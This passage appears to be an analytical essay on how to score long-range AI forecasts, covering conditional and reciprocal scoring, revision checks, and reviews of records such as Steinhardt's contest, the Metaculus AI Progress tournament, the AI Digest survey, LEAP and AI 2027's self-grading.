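The last column averages the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result. For the optimist, that is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If AI reaches the milestone, the optimist must move to 70% and the sceptic to 15%, and neither can claim afterwards that the milestone was irrelevant. But because the optimist gave the milestone an 80% chance and the sceptic 60%, an observer who had trusted them equally should now put only 57% on the optimist being the better guide (80 / (80 + 60)). If the sceptic had given the milestone a 20% chance, that figure would be 80%.

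A milestone is therefore most useful when the two sides disagree about it, since a result they both expect can't settle their dispute. Such milestones may be hard to find. According to the 2022 tournament's report, as quoted by a reader below the announcement, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range.

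Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. These are promising milestones because sceptics and optimists probably disagree about when they will happen. But using them to judge a distant forecast still requires conditional probabilities, and nobody can score those until the distant claim resolves, so the 70% and the 15% in the example are as untested as the original forecasts.

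Conditional forecasts can also mislead people who use them to choose policies. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate and still believe that it saves lives. Licensing rules for AI could look harmful for the same reason if serious accidents prompt them. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the policy took effect immediately, with everything else the same. But only one of the two futures will happen, so the forecast for the other can never be checked against an outcome, however long we wait.

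### Scoring forecasters by what other forecasters say

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser divides people with good track records into separate groups and pays each person according to how close they come to the median forecast of another group. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question well has reason to do the same, because an honest estimate is then the best guess at that group's median.

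Karger and colleagues tested this in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In a control group, the organisers drew the prize-winners at random. The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

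| Basis for prizes | Central forecasts | Five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring for central forecasts. It did significantly worse for the five percentiles, though still better than random prizes. The experiment shows that people will make an effort to predict a panel, but its questions resolved in under four weeks, so it doesn't show that the panel will be right about distant events.

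Karger and colleagues list four ways in which the method can fail:

1. Entrants may expect the other group to be biased and copy the bias.
2. They may ignore information that the others don't have.
3. Everyone may settle for an easy answer that needs no research.
4. Friends in different groups may agree on their answers.

Anonymous groups and visible discussion help with the last two. For private information, the researchers recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a foreign-language article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams don't help with unpublished results inside an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding.

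Shared bias is the most serious problem for AI forecasts. Suppose someone in 2022 had believed that AI had a 30% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and knew that superforecasters were much more doubtful. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded this person for reporting something close to the superforecasters' 2.3% instead of 30%, which was the better forecast.

In the 2022 tournament, participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk, and those most worried about AI risk overestimated how worried the others were. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own view is near the median will predict the median well without any special insight. The result therefore does not show that the less worried are better judges. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using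 measures of how well people predict others' views to supplement ordinary accuracy scores, which is safer than replacing those scores.

### Revisions that drift in one direction

A forecaster's revisions can help us judge their forecasts before any outcome is known. If someone gives an event a 30% chance today but expects to say 40% next month, they should already say 40%. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might give later, weighted by how likely they are to give each one. A forecast of 30% is consistent with an even chance of moving to 50% or to 10%, but not with a steady rise that the forecaster could have predicted.

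Forecasts of AGI have moved mostly in one direction, with AI researchers and Metaculus users both shifting to much earlier dates. This pattern suggests that forecasters were slow to react to the evidence, in which case their current dates may still be too late. Sarma and colleagues argue that the agreement between different methods makes the shift stronger evidence. But the forecasters were all responding to the same surprising AI systems, so their agreement is closer to one observation than to several.

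Forecasts of when AGI will arrive should tend to drift later for as long as it hasn't arrived. If the chance of arrival is 5% every year, the expected wait is always 20 years, so each year without AGI moves the expected date back by a year. This makes the actual drift towards earlier dates more striking than it looks. But a drift in one direction can be sound. Someone who gives an event a 24% chance of happening within a year should lower that by about two percentage points a month as long as nothing happens. To tell whether a drift is a mistake, the organiser has to average revisions over many questions, including those where the event occurred.

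A second check can detect overreaction to news. For a sound forecast that starts at p and ends at 0 or 1, the squared revisions should add up to p(1 − p) on average. Starting from 40%, that is 0.24. If a forecaster goes from 40% to 70%, back to 40% and up to 70% again, the squared revisions already total 0.27 before the question resolves. This could happen by chance on one question, but an average well above the expected total across many questions would be evidence of overreaction.

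Failing these checks can reveal a careless forecaster, but passing both doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate, because someone who says 50% about everything and never changes their mind will also pass.

Judging long-range forecasts also requires a complete record of earlier forecasts. The International Institute of Forecasters (2026) reports that Makridakis critically reviewed his own 2017–18 forecasts of AI's impact before making new ones about AGI. Few forecasters volunteer to do this. In Foresight (2026), Vijay Jyotish describes a procedure for pundits that records a hash of each forecast in the Bitcoin blockchain. This procedure would suit forecasts for 2050, because the proof of their date would not depend on the organiser's website surviving until then.

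### Scoring a date when nothing has arrived

Suppose in January 2022 two people forecast when AGI would arrive. The first gave a 10% chance of arrival before 2026, 10% for 2026 to 2029, and 80% for later or never. The second gave 40%, 20% and 40% for the same periods. AGI did not arrive before 2026.

The organiser can already score the first part of each forecast. The Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.16, and the logarithmic scores are −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The first person is only slightly ahead. They gave what happened a 90% chance and the second person gave it 60%, so the evidence favours the first by three to two. An observer who had trusted both equally should now put 60% on the first.

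The lead could easily reverse. The table gives logarithmic scores for the whole period since January 2022.

| What happens | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No arrival before 2026 (score so far) | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Arrival between 2026 and 2029 | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| No arrival before 2030 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The logarithmic score is convenient here because the scores for successive periods add up to the score for the original forecast. Once 2026 began without AGI, the second person's 20% for the next four years became 20 / 60, or 33%. If AGI arrives in that period, this adds −ln 0.33 = 1.10 to the 0.51 already scored, for a total of 1.61, which is also the score for the original 20%. The organiser can therefore publish a score every year without having to retract any.

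Scoring long-range forecasts before they resolve favours people who expect nothing to happen. Anyone who gave AGI a 0% chance has a perfect record until it arrives. Tetlock and colleagues found the same problem with forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997, specialists gave an average chance of 5% for the following ten years and 11% for 25 years, while generalists gave 13% and 18%. No war came, so the specialists had the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. The absence of war doesn't show whether the specialists were right about the danger or the world was lucky.

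The opposite mistake is to wait and score only the events that have happened. This favours people who expect everything early, because the events they wrongly expected by now are still unresolved and so are not scored.

Asking about more events helps only if their causes differ. If one person gives each of ten independent milestones a 10% chance, another gives each 40%, and none happens, the evidence favours the first person by 58 to one. If all ten depended on the same breakthrough, the evidence would favour the first person by only three to two, the same as for a single milestone. Splitting one event into "by 2024", "by 2025" and "by 2026" adds little for the same reason, because an event that hasn't happened by 2026 can't have happened by the earlier dates.

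How the question is asked also matters. In the 1988 and 1997 studies, forecasters had to choose from multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues recommend asking first how likely the event is ever to happen and then, if it does, by what dates it will be 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened. A forecaster who sees an 80% chance that AGI will ever arrive, and a 50% chance that it arrives before 2026 if it ever does, is giving a 40% chance that it arrives before 2026. An organiser who asks only for the dates can't calculate that 40%, so has no probability to score when 2026 begins without AGI.

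## How forecasts of AI progress have scored so far

Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a main weakness of AGI forecasting. But forecasts of nearer events have begun to resolve, and five records are large or precise enough to examine. What we can learn from each record depends on whether the organiser published a baseline, whether forecasters gave probabilities or only best guesses, how many outcomes there were, and who took part.

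| Record | Who forecast | Published baseline | What they submitted | Outcomes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021–23 | Paid forecasters on the Hypermind platform | Starting scores | Full distributions | 4 in the first year |
| Metaculus AI Progress tournament, from 2020 | Metaculus users competing for prizes | Equal probability across the allowed range | Full distributions | 69 by June 2023 |
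| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 421 people who followed the AI Digest or saw its posts | Starting values | Medians or probabilities, with optional 80% ranges | 10 |
| LEAP, from 2025 | A standing panel of experts, superforecasters and the public | Starting values | Percentiles and probabilities | A handful |
| AI 2027 | Its authors | None | Single numbers and a story | 15 numbers |

None of these baselines rises with the trend. The counts of outcomes also overstate the evidence. If the correlation between outcomes were 0.3, as in the earlier illustration, even 69 questions would provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

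### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best scores AI systems would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. On two of the benchmarks, the first year's results were far out in the tails of the crowd's forecasts.

| AI benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
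|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reported in 2023 that the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their forecasts for the other two benchmarks were closer. Models improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at resisting images designed to fool a classifier.

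The crowd still beat a forecast of no change, with errors in log odds of 1.9 on MATH and 0.5 on MMLU, compared with 2.6 and 1.0. Extending the trend would not have improved on that baseline, because by Planned Obsolescence's figures neither record had risen since the benchmark came out. A better baseline would have been how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That example is easy to pick in hindsight, but a jump like the one on MATH did have a precedent.

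Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, which made the crowd look more confident than it was. But this can't have been the main problem. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH without that limit. They gave roughly a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50% in 2026, and a model reached that level in 2022. The model's developers happened to publish the result on the day the question resolved, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the crowd look much better.

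In mid-2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for July 2023. The outcomes fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, much better than the first year's results. But two outcomes near the middle don't show that his ranges were the right width, since ranges that were far too wide would give the same result. He had also just seen how fast these scores could rise. Experts who answered an AI Impacts survey at about the same time did badly on less familiar targets. They expected AI to need years to write a high-school history essay, but according to Planned Obsolescence it could do so within months.

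### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) evaluates forecasts from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned. The tournament's questions had horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of the 111 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. For each of those 69, Prieto scored Metaculus's combined forecast as it stood when the question closed. He used a logarithmic score, on which higher is better and a forecaster who spread probability evenly over the allowed range would get zero.

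The tournament's average score was 0.70, and about 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. The average for all numerical questions on the site was 2.17. This suggests that the AI questions were harder or attracted less effort, but the comparison is unreliable because the score depends on the range the question writer allows. Doubling the range by adding values that nobody expects would raise every score by 0.69 with natural logarithms, or by 1 with base-2 logarithms, which is roughly as much as the tournament's average.

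Prieto also checked where each outcome fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should fall equally often in each tenth of the distribution. Over all 69 questions they roughly did, but the crowd had made opposite errors that cancelled out. It expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value, were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance.

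Some of these targets had little to do with AI progress. One set of questions covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The finding about AI benchmarks is therefore more useful than the finding about computing power.

When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually very wrong. Outcomes fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. With a well-calibrated crowd, they would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

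Accuracy did not depend on the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100 per question. Beyond 25 people, extra forecasters probably add little because they rely on the same information. Accuracy also did not depend on how far ahead the forecasts looked, but Prieto compared forecasts less than a year ahead with forecasts about two years ahead, and the questions with the longest horizons had not yet resolved.

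Metaculus had run a smaller series in late 2019 and early 2020, recruiting some of its top forecasters and experts in AI safety. They averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions, which is much better than 0.70. But the questions and the people were both different, so we can't tell whether expertise explains the better score.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The AI Digest recruited most of its 421 respondents through posts on X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters put the chance of this turning out extremely badly above 10%. These respondents are far from typical of AI researchers, and even less typical of the public.

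The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with a forecast of no change. Errors are in log odds, except for RE-Bench, which has its own scale. On that scale, 0 is the performance of the code supplied with each task and 1 is the performance of a human expert.

| AI benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of median | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
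| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.57 | 2.10 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.03 | 2.14 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Across the four percentage scores, the median forecast had an average error of 0.54, compared with 1.38 for a forecast of no change. The median did worse only on SWE-bench Verified, where respondents expected scores to rise almost to the maximum.

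The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so combining the groups brought the forecast closer to the outcome. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure. Epoch AI's highest score when it tested o3 was 18.7%, and the organisers used Epoch AI's tests to settle the question.

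The survey's other questions were about AI's effects and risks.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |
| Will OpenAI raise its cybersecurity risk level to medium? | Low | 60% | Yes |
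| Will OpenAI raise its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to high? | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| Will OpenAI raise its model autonomy risk level to medium? | Low | 65% | Yes |

The revenue forecast was too low by 0.93 doublings. If respondents applied a growth rate to the out-of-date starting figure, that figure accounts for about half the error (0.45 doublings). The forecast for public concern was too high by 1.7 doublings, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by only 0.5. On the three questions about risk levels, the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%.

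Only about a third of respondents gave valid 80% ranges. On the five AI benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome, compared with 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. These figures suggest good calibration on benchmarks and overconfidence about revenue, but all 111 revenue ranges were scored against the same outcome. If revenue had been $20 billion, many more of them would probably have contained it.

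People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their average accuracy scores were −0.014 and +0.059, respectively, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, with higher scores being better. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that, since the median respondent was about right on benchmarks and expected human-level AI in 2030, the results naively suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030. The same reasoning would equally support later dates, because the people who gave them forecast the benchmarks about as accurately.

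The leaderboard also mixed people who forecast before the o3 announcement with people who forecast after it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, came 41st of 413 overall but eighth of the 138 who forecast before the announcement. An organiser should rank the two groups separately or ask everyone to forecast on the same day.

The AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research. Most of its questions can't be settled until the year is over.

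### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better designed for learning who forecasts well, because it puts questions to the same people over three years. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and staff of policy research institutes. The experts disagree a great deal, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. A median therefore leaves out much of what the panel believes.

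Few of the questions have resolved, and the early results mostly show that the experts were too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and the best earlier models one each. On a test this short, a model that can solve a third of such problems will often score 12 points higher or lower by luck, so it is hard to tell how much the experts underestimated progress.

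The table compares the panel's median forecasts of METR time horizons with two constant-growth baselines, which assume that time horizons at 80% success grow as fast as those at 50%. METR's estimate at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026.

| Forecaster or baseline | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | When it will reach 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
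| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours | March 2027 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. That estimate was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two groups' medians.

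The experts' forecast for 2026 matches the older, slower trend almost exactly, but their forecast for when AI would reach eight hours is later than that trend implies. Their medians allow more than three years to get from 3.4 hours to eight, which takes about one and a quarter doublings. They may have expected growth to slow sharply in 2027, or they may have thought less carefully about the later date. An organiser could find out which by showing panel members what the trend implies for each question.

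LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Spread evenly over the period, the 60% would mean about a 5% chance of success by then, and less if the experts expected AI to keep improving.

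These early results make the panel look more cautious than it is, because a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong before its deadline. Many of the experts' forecasts for 2030 may be too high, but that won't be known for years.

Some LEAP questions will never have a clear outcome. The panel's AGI question, for example, resolves when more than half of its members agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, put it at 2050. Such a question partly tests how well people predict one another. An earlier survey took a similar approach, asking members to choose between three scenarios for AI progress. After readers objected to how the Institute had presented the answers, it revised its report and the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

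### The authors' grading of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027 gave exact figures for many things, and the project checked them early. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

That figure depends on how the authors averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Treating all 15 predictions alike gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They averaged by category because they consider computing power less informative about the pace of AI progress. This made their own record look worse, but they chose the method after seeing the outcomes.

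The grade for a forecast of the METR time horizon can depend on which version of the forecast the grader uses. At 80% success, progress was 66% as fast as on the originally published graph, which contained an error, and 104% as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' model. The published graph is the fairer test, because it is the forecast that readers could have acted on.

AI 2027's forecasts had mixed results against simple baselines. AI 2027 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score reached only 74.5%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. For OpenAI's annualised revenue, AI 2027 forecast $18 billion and the outcome was about $20 billion. Revenue had been about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, so a forecast of no change would have been far too low. Tripling that figure, as many respondents to the AI Digest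 survey would have done, gives $16.5 billion, which is slightly less accurate than AI 2027's forecast.

The prediction that matters most to the AI 2027 scenario is also the hardest to grade. The scenario predicted that AI would make AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project (2026) graded this as behind pace for 2025, mainly because it had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of that year. One of the forecasters later commented that this arguably made the grade too harsh. By mid-2026 the evidence was still mixed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a METR study that found a speed-up in coding of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff in which the average answer was 4 times. Even a correct figure for coding would overstate the effect on research as a whole, which also depends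 on computing power.

The authors judged that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace. Some were very likely to come true, such as the claim that many companies would find uses for unreliable AI agents. Others were riskier, such as the claim that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors now put that lead at no more than two months.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The revised forecast also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It assumes that a pace measured over less than a year will continue. By November, METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed had cast doubt on that assumption.

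Other authors have graded their own predictions without having given probabilities. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025. It is admirable to publish the misses, but a 48% hit rate is hard to judge without probabilities, because it would be excellent for long shots and poor for near-certainties. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) has the same limitation. It grades eight predictions from the 2024 essay of that name and counts three as on track, one as wrong and four as open or too early to grade.

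### AI systems against people on questions about AI

AI systems have caught up with skilled human forecasters on general questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant and down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July, AI agents' scores on ForecastBench had also become statistically indistinguishable from those of skilled people.

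We can't tell from either result whether people or bots are better at forecasting AI. AI was one of 17 subjects in Metaculus's spring contest, and Metaculus gave no separate scores for it. Even separate scores would have been based on only a few questions, because people and bots shared just 99 across all subjects. Metaculus could pool the AI questions from several seasons.

One study has directly compared people with an AI model, but the model was an old one. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), researchers gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 scientific advances in AI. On yes-or-no questions, people were right 73% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5%, barely better than chance. People also did better on multiple-choice questions (67% against 40%) and on the timing of advances. Most of the advances had happened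 before the people took part, and although the researchers told them to skip any they recognised, some people may have half-remembered an answer. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o was poor at this task, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Do the errors lean one way?

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have mostly been too low. This was true for MATH and MMLU in Steinhardt's contest, for the benchmark questions on Metaculus, and in both the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and LEAP's first results. In the AI Digest survey, four of the five median forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly.

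Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches the same conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what those leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. He says his own forecasts were also too slow.

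The tendency to predict too little progress depends on who is forecasting. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who expected rapid progress, were close to right on average, and AI 2027 predicted more progress in 2025 than occurred. Raising every forecast to correct for this tendency would be a mistake. On SWE-bench Verified, it would have made both the survey's median and AI 2027's figure less accurate.

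The records are also less independent than they look, because they cover the same few years and several use the same benchmarks. Language models improved faster than most people expected in those years. The records are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated progress in this period, but much weaker evidence about what forecasters will do after a slowdown, since none of them includes a long one.

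### Are impacts harder to forecast than capabilities?

Epoch AI concluded that respondents to the 2025 survey predicted AI benchmark scores well but had mixed results predicting real-world effects. Because revenue grew so much, dividing their errors by those of a no-change forecast allows a fairer comparison between the two kinds of prediction.

| Target | Median's error as a share of the error of no change |
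|---|---|
| Four AI benchmarks | 39% |
| AI companies' revenue | 34% |
| Public concern | 350% |

By this measure, respondents forecast revenue about as well as benchmark scores. Their revenue forecasts were too low by almost half, but revenue had grown more than sixfold from the figure they were given. On public concern, they would have done far better to predict no change. These two results differ too much to show that impacts in general are harder to forecast. The Metaculus tournament doesn't settle the question either, because its economic forecasts showed no clear bias.

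There are still good reasons to expect AI's impacts to be harder to forecast. Epoch AI suggests that respondents had less good data on them to extrapolate from. Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding differ by a factor of almost four, so a forecast could be right according to one source and badly wrong according to another. Many impacts also depend on decisions by a few people, such as the OpenAI staff who set a risk level.

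Politics and culture may be even harder to forecast. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the following five years. The story's technical forecasts mostly held up, including the move from chatbots to agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Its forecasts of a surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines were mostly wrong. AI 2027 also wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

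Nardo's explanation is that technical trends, unlike political ones, can be extended on a graph. That is plausible, but a story also commits its author to one version of events, and a detailed political prediction can be wrong in many ways. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for the individual claims, so nobody can tell whether he was wrong about politics more often than he expected.
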